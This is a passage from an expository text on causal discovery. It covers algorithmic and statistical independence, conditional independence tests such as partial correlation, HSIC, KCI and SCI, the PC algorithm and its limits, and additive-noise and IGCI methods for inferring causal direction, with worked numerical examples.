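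Janzing and Schölkopf's rule for telling cause from effect compares the complexities of distributions, which are no easier to compute. If each distribution has a finite table of probabilities, we can approximate its complexity from above. But the rule compares the sums of complexities for the two causal directions, and one direction may have the lower estimate only because we have found better programs for it. With infinitely many outcomes, even approximation from above fails in general, because no finite run can confirm that a program gives the right probability for every outcome.

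### What samples and strings can establish

Statistical independence is hard to establish too. Two variables X and Y are independent exactly when

E[f(X) g(Y)] = E[f(X)] × E[g(Y)]

for every pair of functions f and g for which these averages exist. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that a finite sample can never show this for all pairs. For example, if X is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and Y is its square, X and Y are uncorrelated. We detect the dependence only when we compare Y with X². If that comparison showed nothing, some more complicated pair of functions might still be correlated.

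However, a sample can provide evidence against independence. If we choose f and g in advance and find a strong correlation between f(X) and g(Y), we can reject independence at a chosen significance level. Testing other functions wouldn't change that correlation.

With strings, this asymmetry disappears. A short program that computes y from x may exist even if we haven't found it. If we do find one, x and y may still share almost no information, because x itself may have a short program that we have missed. Someone who compared two files of π's digits without recognising them would be in this position. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that for strings we can show neither dependence nor independence.

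This is true in general, but not for every pair of strings. A short program for either string shows that the two share little. If we know that x records 1,000 fair coin tosses, a 128-bit program that computes x from y is overwhelming evidence of dependence. This evidence is statistical, because it depends on knowing the distribution of x. Janzing and Schölkopf respond to the problem by treating Kolmogorov complexity as an idealisation, meant to suggest which practical rules of inference are worth developing.

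## Independence tests on samples in place of shared information

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data usually collect an i.i.d. sample and test whether the variables are statistically independent, rather than compare single strings. For large samples, the two approaches measure the same dependence, because the expected algorithmic mutual information per observed pair tends to the statistical mutual information I(X;Y).

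### How samples stand in for strings

The required sample size depends on the joint distribution. Suppose a company sells 1,024 products. X is the company's 10-bit code for a randomly chosen product, and Y is a supplier's 10-bit code for the same product. If the supplier assigned its codes at random, the table that matches the two sets of codes takes about 8,800 bits to describe.

X determines Y, so the statistical mutual information is 10 bits per pair, or 1,000 bits for 100 pairs. But few products occur twice among 100 random choices, so the X-codes hardly help describe the Y-codes, and the two lists share only about 50 bits. With 10,000 pairs, nearly every product occurs. The X-codes then reduce the description of the Y-codes from 100,000 bits to the 8,800 bits of the table, which saves about 9.1 bits per pair.

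The bounds given earlier allow a shortfall of up to about K(P) bits, where K(P) is the complexity of the joint distribution. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that the statistical part dominates when it is much larger than K(P). When it is not, describing a dependence may take more bits than it saves, as with the 100 product codes.

The algorithmic measure can also exceed the statistical one. In the earlier example of two rows of 1,000 coins with biases in the same order, a test that compares tosses detects no dependence, yet the two records share about 1,000 bits. We could detect this link by treating the 1,000 positions as the sample and correlating the proportions of heads in the two rows, but only if we thought to match the coins by position. If someone had scrambled the second row's biases using a cipher with a short key, the correlation would disappear but nearly all the shared information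 would remain.

Whether two identical strings are evidence of dependence depends on what counts as one observation. Suppose x and y are the same string of 1,000 random-looking bits. If each position is a separate draw of a pair of binary variables, 1,000 matches are overwhelming evidence of dependence. But if each string is a single value of a string-valued variable, we have only one observation, and no statistical test can reject independence. Both variables might be constants, which are independent of everything.

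Janzing and Schölkopf's theory requires a causal explanation whether the link is between the individual bits of x and y or between the mechanisms that produced the strings. The mechanisms might be linked because one engineer designed two machines that emit the same string. A statistical test can detect a link between bits because it assumes repeated draws, which rules out the possibility that each string was fixed in advance.

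### The ideal test

We can explain what practical tests approximate by first asking whether an observation x could have come from a single distribution P. An e-test is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if x comes from P. It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet that is fair or unfavourable under P. If P is true, the probability of a payout of 1,000 dollars or more is at most one in a thousand, so a payout that large is evidence against P. Every e-test has the form Q(x)/P(x), where Q is an alternative distribution whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The logarithm of this ratio measures the evidence in bits.

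We can split the dollar among many bets, and the total payout is again an e-test. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a combination of all e-tests that a program can approximate from below, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. Its evidence equals the randomness deficiency −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P*), up to a constant. The combination is universal because its evidence is lower than that of any e-test it includes by at most a constant, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe that test and does not depend on x.

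For example, suppose P describes 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and we observe 600 heads. There are about 2⁹⁶⁶ sequences with exactly 600 heads, and stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits. We can describe the sequence in 976 bits instead of 1,000, so its randomness deficiency is at least 24 bits minus a constant. A test that only counts heads would detect this anomaly, but it would miss a sequence that alternates between heads and tails, which has a deficiency of nearly 1,000 bits.

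Independence is a broader hypothesis, because X and Y may have any distributions as long as they are independent. Bauwens (2009), in *Influence tests I*, handles this with the same weights as the independence tests described earlier, where each string x has a weight m(x) of about 2 to the power −K(x). Apart from a constant factor, m(x) is at least as large as the probability of x under any distribution that a program can approximate from below. The product m(x)m(y) plays the same role for independent pairs, and m(x,y) for pairs in general. The ideal test of independence is the ratio

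m(x,y) / (m(x) m(y)),

and its logarithm is the algorithmic mutual information, up to a constant.

If we know P and can compute it, running more programs gives better lower bounds on the randomness deficiency, because our estimates of K(x|P*) can only fall. The ideal test of independence also requires estimates of K(x) and K(y), and shared information can't be approximated from above or below. Evidence of dependence is therefore much easier to establish when we know the individual distributions of X and Y.

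Bauwens extends the ideal test to two time series, x and y, by comparing how well the past of y predicts y with how well the pasts of both series predict it. Suppose x consists of 1,000 random bits, and y repeats them one step later. The past of x then saves about 1,000 bits in predicting y, but the past of y saves nothing in predicting x. The comparison is an algorithmic version of Granger causality, a standard method in economics that compares prediction errors. For series drawn from a computable distribution P, the expected saving differs from its Shannon counterpart by at most about K(P).

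A practical test looks for one family of patterns, such as straight-line relationships, and is valid only for a limited class of distributions. If its assumptions hold and it finds strong evidence of dependence, the ideal test would too, but it can miss other kinds of dependence that the ideal test would cover.

### Partial correlation

The oldest practical tests assume the variables are jointly Gaussian, in which case zero correlation implies independence. Suppose that rainfall X affects soil moisture Z, which affects crop growth Y, and that the correlations in a sample of 200 fields are 0.8 between X and Z, 0.5 between Z and Y, and 0.4 between X and Y.

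To test whether X and Y are dependent, we convert their correlation r into Fisher's z-score,

½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − k − 3),

where n is the sample size and k is the number of variables held fixed. If the true correlation is zero, the score is approximately standard normal, so it lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. For rainfall and crop growth the score is 5.9, so we reject independence.

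For Gaussian variables, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), or about 0.126 bits per field when r is 0.4. A code that uses the correlation can therefore save about 25 bits when describing the crop measurements, minus the few bits needed to state the correlation.

The partial correlation measures the relationship that remains between X and Y when we hold Z fixed. It is the correlation between the errors that are left after predicting X and Y from Z with straight lines, and we can compute it from the three ordinary correlations:

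(0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.

The partial correlation in this example is exactly zero, because 0.4 equals 0.8 × 0.5. A real sample from a chain would rarely give zero, but with 200 fields, any value between about −0.14 and 0.14 is compatible with independence at the 5% level.

The table shows the scores for all six tests, and what they would be if a sample of only 30 fields had the same correlations.

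| Test | Correlation | Score, 200 fields | Score, 30 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.40 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| X and Z | 0.80 | 15.4 | 5.7 |
| Z and Y | 0.50 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| X and Y given Z | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| X and Z given Y | 0.76 | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Z and Y given X | 0.33 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

With 200 fields, we accept only that rainfall and crop growth are independent given soil moisture, as the chain implies. With 30 fields, we would also accept that soil moisture and crop growth are independent given rainfall, which is wrong.

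### Kernel tests

Correlation misses some curved relationships, such as the earlier example in which Y is the square of X. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can detect them using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

To compute HSIC, we make a table of the similarities between all pairs of x-values and another for the y-values. We then centre each table, so that its rows and columns average zero, multiply the two tables entry by entry, and take the average. The result is positive if observations with similar x-values also tend to have similar y-values, as they do when Y is the square of X. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

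We can find out how large HSIC tends to be under independence by recomputing it after shuffling the y-values, which destroys any relationship with the x-values. If x and y are independent, the probability that the original value exceeds those from all 999 random shuffles is at most one in a thousand. This bound holds for any sample size and any distribution.

Testing conditional independence is harder because shuffling all the y-values would also destroy their relationship with Z. If Z has only a few values, we can shuffle within each group of observations that share a value. But if Z is continuous, each value normally occurs only once, so there is nothing to shuffle. In 2011, Kun Zhang and colleagues proposed KCI, a conditional version of HSIC. It uses regression to remove the part of X and Y that Z predicts, then compares the similarities of what is left, giving more weight to pairs of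 observations with similar values of Z.

This test often reports dependence where there is none. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to errors in the regressions. If the predictions of X and Y are both too low for the same values of Z, the leftovers are correlated, and the test reports a dependence between X and Y. In simulations, the false positive rate was 21% when the regressions and the tested dependence involved the same component of Z, and 10% when they involved different components.

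The test's result also depends on the kernel for Z. He and colleagues give an example in which X and Y are positively correlated for some values of Z and negatively correlated for others, so that the correlations average to zero. A test that averages over all values of Z can't detect this dependence, while a kernel that is too narrow compares too few observations. Choosing the kernel that makes the test most sensitive helps, but with limited data the test can then also detect patterns caused by regression errors.

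### A test based on code lengths

Estimating conditional mutual information from observed frequencies, the obvious approach for discrete variables, fails when the variables have many values. *Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using Stochastic Complexity* (Marx and Vreeken, 2019) describes a sample of 1,000 observations in which Y has four values, X₁ has 1,000 possible values and X₂ has eight. Both X₁ and X₂ appear to determine Y exactly, but if each value of X₁ occurs only once, X₁ would appear to determine any variable.

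Kolmogorov complexity distinguishes the two cases. The rule that computes Y from X₂ is a table with eight entries of 2 bits each, so it takes 16 bits. The rule for X₁ needs 1,000 entries, or 2,000 bits, which is no shorter than listing the values of Y. Marx and Vreeken's test, called SCI, replaces Kolmogorov complexity with stochastic complexity, a computable code length that belongs to the minimum description length approach. For n observations of a variable with k values, it is

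S = n × (entropy of the observed frequencies) + log₂ C(k,n),

where the second term is the cost of not knowing the frequencies in advance. To describe X given Z, we encode each group of observations with the same value of Z separately and add up the lengths. SCI then reports a dependence between X and Y given Z if

S(X|Z) − S(X|Z,Y)

is positive, that is, if knowing Y as well shortens the code. The result can depend on which variable we encode, so the test computes it both ways and uses the larger value.

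Suppose that 30 of 50 treated patients recover, compared with 20 of 50 untreated patients. Encoding all the outcomes together takes 100 bits plus a penalty of 3.7 bits, for a total of 103.7. Encoding the two groups separately takes 97.1 bits plus a penalty of 6.5 bits, for a total of 103.6. The separate encoding is slightly shorter, so the SCI result is dependence. If 29 treated and 21 untreated patients recovered, the separate encoding would take 104.7 bits in total, and the result would be independence.

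The extra code length acts as a threshold for the estimated mutual information. In the example with 100 patients, the threshold is 2.8 bits in total, which gives a false-positive rate of about 5%. With 10,000 patients in equal groups, the threshold is about 6 bits and the rate falls to about 0.4%. The threshold per patient shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and Marx and Vreeken proved that the SCI score divided by n converges to the conditional mutual information. They also found that SCI misses fewer dependences than commonly used tests.

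### From test results to a graph

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, combines the results of many tests into a causal graph. It has three stages:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line. For each pair, test whether the variables are independent, first on their own, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. As soon as a test finds independence, delete the line and record which variables were held fixed.
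2. Find all cases where X and Y are both joined to Z but not to each other. If Z was not among the variables held fixed when the line between X and Y was deleted, draw a collider, X → Z ← Y.
3. Add any further arrowheads that are needed to avoid creating new colliders or cycles.

For the 200 fields, all three pairs are dependent at first. Rainfall and crop growth become independent when we hold soil moisture fixed, so the algorithm deletes the line between them and keeps the other two. Soil moisture is not a collider, because holding it fixed removed the dependence. The algorithm returns X — Z — Y without arrowheads, which represents the chain, the reversed chain and the fork.

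When the same correlations come from 30 fields, the algorithm also deletes the line between soil moisture and crop growth, because the test does not reject their independence given rainfall. This leaves crop growth unconnected to any other variable, even though its correlation with soil moisture is statistically significant. The algorithm never checks whether the final graph explains all the dependences it found.

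Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, list the assumptions behind constraint-based algorithms: the Markov condition, faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and correct test results. They consider the last assumption the most fragile in practice. A false positive can leave a line that should have been deleted. A false negative deletes a real line and can also make the algorithm misplace a collider, which may affect the direction of other arrows.

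PC can also fail when every test gives the right answer. In *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) describe four variables where the first affects the fourth only through the other two, and the effects along the different routes cancel. PC finds that the first and fourth variables are independent when nothing is held fixed, so it draws colliders at both middle variables. A more cautious variant of PC tries other sets of neighbours, finds that the results conflict, and leaves these directions open. No algorithm can determine these directions from the joint distribution alone, because the graph with the colliders could produce the same distribution if its own effects cancelled.

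In another of their examples, two cancellations cause PC to delete lines it needs later. The third and fourth variables are independent only if we hold both the first and second fixed, but by then the first is no longer a neighbour of either. PC therefore never tests them with both held fixed, and it keeps a false line between them.

Jahn and colleagues' own algorithm avoids this by choosing the variables to hold fixed from a separately estimated network. For linear Gaussian models, they proved a bound on the expected proportion of false discoveries, counting both wrong lines and wrong directions. If each variable has at most four neighbours, the tests use a level of 1%, and the estimated network has at most a 1% chance of missing a line it needs, the bound is (4 + 1) × 1% + 1% = 6%. The guarantee requires a much weaker assumption than faithfulness.

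The number of tests is also a problem. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) proved in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* that any algorithm of this kind needs a number of tests that grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to each other by lines of undetermined direction. Their own algorithm needs close to this minimum number.

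The order of the tests can also affect the result, because each deletion changes which variables count as neighbours. *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes PC-stable, a variant in which the choice of lines to delete doesn't depend on that order.

### No test works without assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that conditional independence given a continuous variable Z is untestable in general. Suppose X, Y and Z have a joint density. If a test reports dependence with probability at most 5% whenever X and Y are independent given Z, it also reports dependence with probability at most 5% whenever they are dependent given Z. Such a test detects dependence no better than one that ignores the data and reports dependence at random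 5% of the time.

Shah and Peters showed that any test that often detects dependence between X and Y given Z will also often report dependence in some cases where X and Y are independent given Z, however many decimals of Z it uses. Roughly, this is because Z can contain information in digits the test doesn't use. Suppose that X and Y are dependent given Z, and that a test uses only the first six decimals of Z. If we replace the later decimals with a code for X, Z determines X, so X and Y are now independent given Z. But the test receives the same data as before, so if it often reported dependence then, it will now often be wrong.

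He and colleagues give an example in which A and B are each the thirtieth decimal of C plus separate noise. A and B are strongly dependent, and C seems to have nothing to do with either. Yet A and B are independent given C, as we would discover if we knew which decimal to look at.

The theorem covers every rule for turning data into a verdict, including rules that no program can carry out, so exact values of Kolmogorov complexity would not remove this limit. They would help in simple cases like the thirtieth decimal, because that location takes few bits to describe. But for any sample size, some hiding places take more bits to describe than the apparent dependence between X and Y would save. In those cases, a test based on Kolmogorov complexity would wrongly report dependence.

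Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the one in the theorem. For each distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent, the false-positive rate eventually falls to 5% or less as the sample grows, but the sample size needed can vary between distributions without any upper limit. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) settled an open question by proving that no such test can also detect every dependence, even with unlimited data. For any such test, there are dependent distributions for which the probability of detection stays arbitrarily close to 5%, however large the sample. Earlier papers, including the one that introduced KCI, had claimed otherwise, and one of the KCI paper's authors has acknowledged a gap in its proof.

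Sutherland also showed that useful tests can meet this weaker guarantee. One of them estimates the strength of the conditional dependence on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports dependence with a probability that rises with the estimate. If we set it to detect any strength of 0.1 or more, its probability of reporting dependence tends, as the sample grows, to 100% for those strengths and to 5% + 95% × 0.2 = 24% for a strength of 0.02. If we instead lower the threshold towards zero as the sample grows, the test eventually detects every dependence, but its false-positive rate gets arbitrarily close to 100% for some conditionally independent distributions at some sample sizes.

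He et al. doubt that deliberately hidden information explains the failures that researchers see in practice. They proved that if we knew exactly how X and Y depend on Z, a version of KCI would be valid at every sample size and would detect every dependence given enough data. The difficulty is therefore in estimating those two relationships, an ordinary statistical problem that more data or better regressions can reduce.

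*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the kinds of assumptions that make testing possible. One is a parametric model, such as the Gaussian distribution that partial correlation assumes. Another is that we know how X depends on Z, perhaps from a large separate data set, and a third is that the distributions of X and Y change smoothly with Z. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) assumes that X tends to increase with Z. In each case, the test's result is only as reliable as the assumption, and the same data usually can't confirm that assumption.

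### Tests came before the algorithmic theory

Researchers developed independence tests to learn about probabilities from samples, so they didn't need a theory of single strings. They were not responding to the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity. Partial correlation and the rank test of independence that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948 are both older than Kolmogorov complexity. Spirtes and Glymour published the PC algorithm in 1991, 17 years before Janzing and Schölkopf's preprint.

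Statisticians use practical independence tests that rest on assumptions about the distribution. Janzing and Schölkopf treat these tests as a precedent for their proposal to replace Kolmogorov complexity with computable measures, which rest on assumptions of their own. Uncomputability helps explain why the algorithmic theory has not displaced the tests. The theory did lead to a new test, SCI, when Marx and Vreeken started from algorithmic independence and looked for something they could compute.

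The two problems are easy to confuse. In an online discussion of causes that show no correlation with their effects, one commenter guessed why algorithms can't recover some causal graphs from statistical data. He suggested that detecting all mutual information between variables would amount to computing Kolmogorov complexity, and so to solving the halting problem. The person who raised the subject replied that this was wrong and Kolmogorov complexity would play no part in the argument.

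The commenter's reasoning applies to strings, but not to random variables observed in repeated draws. Sutherland proves that there is an independence test for two variables that keeps its false-positive rate below a chosen level at every sample size and, as the data accumulate, settles on the right answer with probability 1. This holds for every joint distribution, however complex. We can't tell from the data when the test has settled, just as we can't tell when an estimate of K(x) has reached its final value. Even a perfect independence test would not detect a cause whose effects cancel exactly, because the variables are then independent.

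## Inferring direction from independent residuals

Dependence is symmetric, so we can't tell which of two variables is the cause by testing whether they are independent. Any two continuous variables can each be written as a function of the other and independent noise, so assuming that the effect has this form doesn't identify the cause either. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) shows that the noise can be the rank of each y-value among the y-values that occur with the same x, on a scale from 0 to 1. This rank has the same uniform distribution for every x, so it is independent of X, and x and the rank together determine y. The same construction works with X and Y swapped. To infer the direction, we need an assumption about how the noise enters the function.

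### Additive noise

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, assume that

Y = f(X) + E, with E independent of X,

where f can be any function. In this additive noise model, a change in X can shift the distribution of Y but can't alter its shape. They test the model in both directions:

1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and subtract the predictions from the y-values to get the residuals.
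2. Test whether the residuals are independent of X, for example with HSIC.
3. Repeat both steps with X and Y swapped.

If only one direction passes, it is the inferred causal direction. If both pass, the data don't determine the direction. If neither passes, the relationship is more complicated than the model allows.

For example, let X be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let E be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X² + E. The table shows the six equally likely cases.

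| X | E | Y | Residual when predicting Y | Residual when predicting X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When we predict Y from X, the residual is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, whatever X is, so X → Y passes. When we predict X from Y, the residual is −0.5 or 0.5 if Y is 1 and zero otherwise, so Y → X fails. Fitting a different curve wouldn't make the reverse residuals independent of Y, because X has two possible values when Y is 1 and only one otherwise, while independent noise has the same spread at every value of Y. The reverse residuals are uncorrelated with Y, so a correlation test wouldn't detect this dependence.

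With continuous variables, the slope of the curve matters in a similar way. In one of Hoyer and colleagues' examples, f(x) = x + x³, and both X and the noise are Gaussian. The curve is steepest far from zero, so we can infer X more precisely from an extreme value of Y than from a value near zero.

They also tried the method on eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. The model in which an eruption's duration causes the waiting time until the next one had a p-value of 0.5, meaning that residuals at least this dependent would occur half the time if the model were true. The reverse model had a p-value of about 4 in a billion. When they paired each waiting time with the duration of the eruption that followed it, they could reject both directions.

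The method worked less well on altitude and temperature at 349 German weather stations. The p-value was 0.017 for altitude causing temperature and about 10⁻¹⁴ for the reverse. At the 2% level that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations, a strict test would reject both directions. Mooij and colleagues explain that errors in the fitted curve can make the residuals depend on X even if the true noise doesn't, and they knew of no threshold that corrects for this. They therefore assume that exactly one direction fits and choose the one with the less dependent residuals, which means they can no longer reject both. They proved that this rule finds the right direction in the limit of unlimited data if the regression method converges to the true curve.

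We can also compare the directions by adding the entropy of the supposed cause to the entropy of the residuals. In the table, the total is 2.58 bits for X → Y and 3.50 bits for Y → X. The 0.92-bit difference is the mutual information between Y and the reverse residuals. A code that describes the cause and the residuals separately is therefore shorter in the direction with independent residuals.

### When both directions pass

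Suppose that Y = 2X + E, where X and E are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Y then has variance 5, and the best prediction of X from Y is 0.4Y. This leaves the residual

X − 0.4Y = 0.2X − 0.4E.

The residual's covariance with Y is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the reverse direction also passes the test, and more data won't change that.

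*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem to explain why inferring direction from residuals depends on whether the variables are Gaussian. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Here X and E appear both in Y and in the reverse residual, so if either is not Gaussian, fitting a straight line in the reverse direction leaves residuals that depend on Y. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues used this asymmetry in 2006 in LiNGAM, a method for linear models. LiNGAM works poorly in small samples when the noise is close to Gaussian.

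Other exceptions exist but are rare. Hoyer and colleagues found one in which Y = −X + E, X and E follow the skewed Gumbel distribution, and a curved function fits in reverse. They also proved that, under smoothness conditions, for nearly any fixed curve and noise distribution, the log densities of X that allow a reverse model lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all log densities has infinitely many dimensions. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen's result that all the exceptions fall into five classes. No class includes a function that takes the same value at two different points, so such a function always makes the direction identifiable.

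### What the reverse direction would require

Not all causes in nature act through additive noise, though the residual test seems to assume that they do. Janzing and Steudel drop this assumption in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*. They suppose that Y causes X through a mechanism of any form, and ask how the data could still fit an additive noise model from X to Y.

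In the example with Y = X² + E, this would take a coincidence. If Y were the cause, a source would emit 1 with probability ⅓ and each of 0, 2, 4 and 5 with probability ⅙. A machine would turn 0 into 0, 2 into 1, 4 and 5 into 2, and 1 into 0 or 1 at random. If we keep the machine but change the source to emit 1 with probability ½ and each other value with probability ⅛, the noise is no longer independent of X. The probability that E = Y − X² is 0 becomes ⅓ when X is 0, ⅔ when X is 1, and ½ when X is 2. The additive model from X to Y therefore holds only if the source's probabilities match the machine.

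For smooth, positive densities, Janzing and Steudel express this match as an equation. In an additive noise model, log p(x,y) is the sum of log p(x) and the log density of the noise at y − f(x). Taking second derivatives gives

∂²/∂y² log p(y) = −∂²/∂y² log p(x|y) − (1/f′(x)) ∂²/∂x∂y log p(x|y),

where f′(x) is the slope of f. The equation holds at every x where the slope isn't zero, so we can pick one such point, x₀. If we know P(X|Y) and f′(x₀), we know how log p(y) curves at every y. To recover P(Y) completely, we only need the slope of log p(y) at one point y₀, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Writing s(y₀) for that slope, the lower bound on the shared information is

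I(P(Y) : P(X|Y)) ≥ K(P(Y)) − K(x₀, f′(x₀)) − K(y₀, s(y₀)) up to a constant.

Suppose that x₀ and y₀ are both 0, and that each of the two slopes takes 20 bits to describe. If P(Y) is an irregular distribution with a complexity of 500 bits, it shares at least 500 − 40 = 460 bits with P(X|Y). This violates the independence of mechanisms, so we reject Y → X. But if P(Y) is a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation take 20 bits each, the bound is 40 − 40 = 0. In the linear Gaussian case, the two distributions in fact share no information, because P(X|Y) doesn't help describe the mean and standard deviation of Y. The inference is therefore safer when P(Y) is complex.

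The residual test doesn't measure the complexity of P(Y), which no program could compute exactly. Janzing and Steudel show, however, that this complexity rises by about d/2 bits each time we halve the permitted error, if P(Y) is a typical member of a family of distributions with d parameters. The increase is about 25 bits for a distribution with 50 parameters and about one bit for a Gaussian, which has two.

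The residual test is a computable stand-in for the independence of mechanisms, but it detects only one kind of violation. If the test passes for X → Y and P(Y) is complex, that is evidence that P(Y) and P(X|Y) share information, but it doesn't establish that P(X) and P(Y|X) share none. For example, if X and the noise had the same complicated distribution, P(X) and P(Y|X) would share information, but the forward residuals would still be independent of X.

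Real data fit an additive noise model only approximately, so the bound must also allow for small deviations. Janzing and Steudel prove such a version for variables with finitely many values, but with 11 values and a permitted error of 0.01 bits, it requires the mutual information between X and the noise to be below about 10⁻¹⁸ bits. Estimates of mutual information have errors of roughly one divided by the sample size, so no realistic sample could confirm this. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the residual test may work without it, though the theorem then gives no guarantee.

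### Relations with almost no noise

If Y is a noiseless, invertible function of X, we can predict each variable perfectly from the other, so there are no residuals to test. In *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012) instead infer the causal direction from the shape of the function, using a method called information-geometric causal inference (IGCI).

Suppose that f is increasing, and that we have rescaled both variables to run from 0 to 1. If X is the cause, its distribution should be unrelated to f, so the x-values shouldn't crowd into the regions where f is especially steep or flat. IGCI expresses this as

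∫ p(x) log₂ f′(x) dx ≈ ∫ log₂ f′(x) dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The condition says that p(x) and the logarithm of the slope are uncorrelated. It is equivalent to a sum of relative entropies, which measure in bits how far one distribution is from another. The distance of P(Y) from uniform equals the distance of P(X) from uniform, plus the distance from uniform that f would produce given a uniform input. The sum resembles Pythagoras' theorem for a right-angled triangle, so the condition is known as orthogonality.

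The average slope of f is 1, because the curve rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1. The average logarithm of the slope is therefore negative unless f is a straight line. So if X is the cause, the score

C = ∫ p(x) log₂ f′(x) dx

should be negative. It also equals the entropy of Y minus the entropy of X, using the version of entropy for continuous variables, so IGCI takes the variable with the lower entropy to be the effect. To estimate the score from slopes, we sort the data by x, divide each step in y by the matching step in x, and average the logarithms.

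If X is uniform and Y = X², the score is −0.44 bits, and IGCI correctly infers X → Y. The y-values are concentrated near 0, where the inverse function √y is steepest. *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) explains why this counts against Y → X. Only a small part of the interval can have a slope far above the average. If we drew n y-values uniformly and independently of the inverse function, the logarithms of its slopes at those points would add up to c bits or more with probability at most 2^−c. In this example, the expected sum for 100 observations is 44 bits. The product of the slopes is thus an e-test of the hypothesis that the y-values are uniform and unrelated to the function.

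The "uniform" in that hypothesis is a choice, called the reference measure. Scaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 corresponds to a uniform reference, and scaling them to equal variance corresponds to a Gaussian one. The choice can reverse the inferred direction. Suppose that Y = X² again, but X has the density p(x) = 2x, so that large values are more common. With a uniform reference, the score is now 0.28 bits, so IGCI wrongly infers Y → X. With a Gaussian reference, it is −0.01 bits, which barely favours X → Y. Daniušis and colleagues found such disagreements surprisingly rare in their experiments. Mooij and colleagues argue that the problem isn't well defined without a reference measure, and compare choosing one to choosing a kernel in machine learning.

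Algorithmically independent objects can still be correlated. In the same example, the density 2x peaks where x² is steepest, so the two are correlated, but both are so simple that they share almost no algorithmic information. Y is uniform here, so a uniform Y with X = √Y would produce the same data. With exact Kolmogorov complexities, we would reject neither direction, whereas IGCI with a uniform reference picks the wrong one. In simulations, Daniušis and colleagues also found some combinations of simple functions and simple distributions for which IGCI was wrong every time. It did much better with an irregular function, because the peaks of the input density then rarely coincide with the function's steep regions.

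Daniušis and colleagues proved that noise does not change the sign of the entropy comparison if it satisfies a condition on its shape and stays below a limit set by the gap between the two entropies. Beyond that limit, noise can raise the entropy of Y above that of X and reverse the inferred direction. The slope estimate is also sensitive to rounding, because neighbouring points with equal values give slopes of zero or infinity.

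### Hidden causes, uneven noise and the wrong curve

Both methods assume that X and Y have no common cause. Suppose a barometer reading X is a nearly perfect copy of the air pressure, and wind speed Y is a function of the pressure plus independent noise. Y is then also a function of the reading plus independent noise, so the residual test can lead us to conclude that the reading causes the wind. Using Kolmogorov complexity wouldn't prevent this mistake, since the distribution of readings and the rule linking them to the wind share no information.

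In other cases, a hidden cause makes the test reject both directions. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (Klippert, Huynh and Marx, 2026) treats a double rejection as a sign of confounding or a misspecified model. A rule that always picks the better direction discards this information. Methods designed to flag hidden causes are still weak. In a comparison in *FoundCause* (2026) that hid a random 15% of the variables, all three methods scored below 0.1, where 1 is perfect.

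One approach is to model the hidden causes. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (2025) counts the separate sources of variation in X using the rank of a matrix of cumulants, which are statistics that extend the mean and variance to higher powers. Apart from the hidden causes, X contains only its own noise if it causes Y, but also contains Y's noise if Y causes it. Nonlinear relationships are harder to handle. *Use of Prior Knowledge to Discover Causal Additive Models with Unobserved Variables* (2024) explains that regression can't fully remove the influence of an earlier variable that affects X through a hidden one.

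Noise that varies with the cause also violates the additive model. For example, the length of an abalone, a kind of shellfish, varies more at some ages than at others. Hoyer and colleagues' test still favoured age as the cause of length, but we can also allow for the variation explicitly by assuming that

Y = f(X) + g(X)N,

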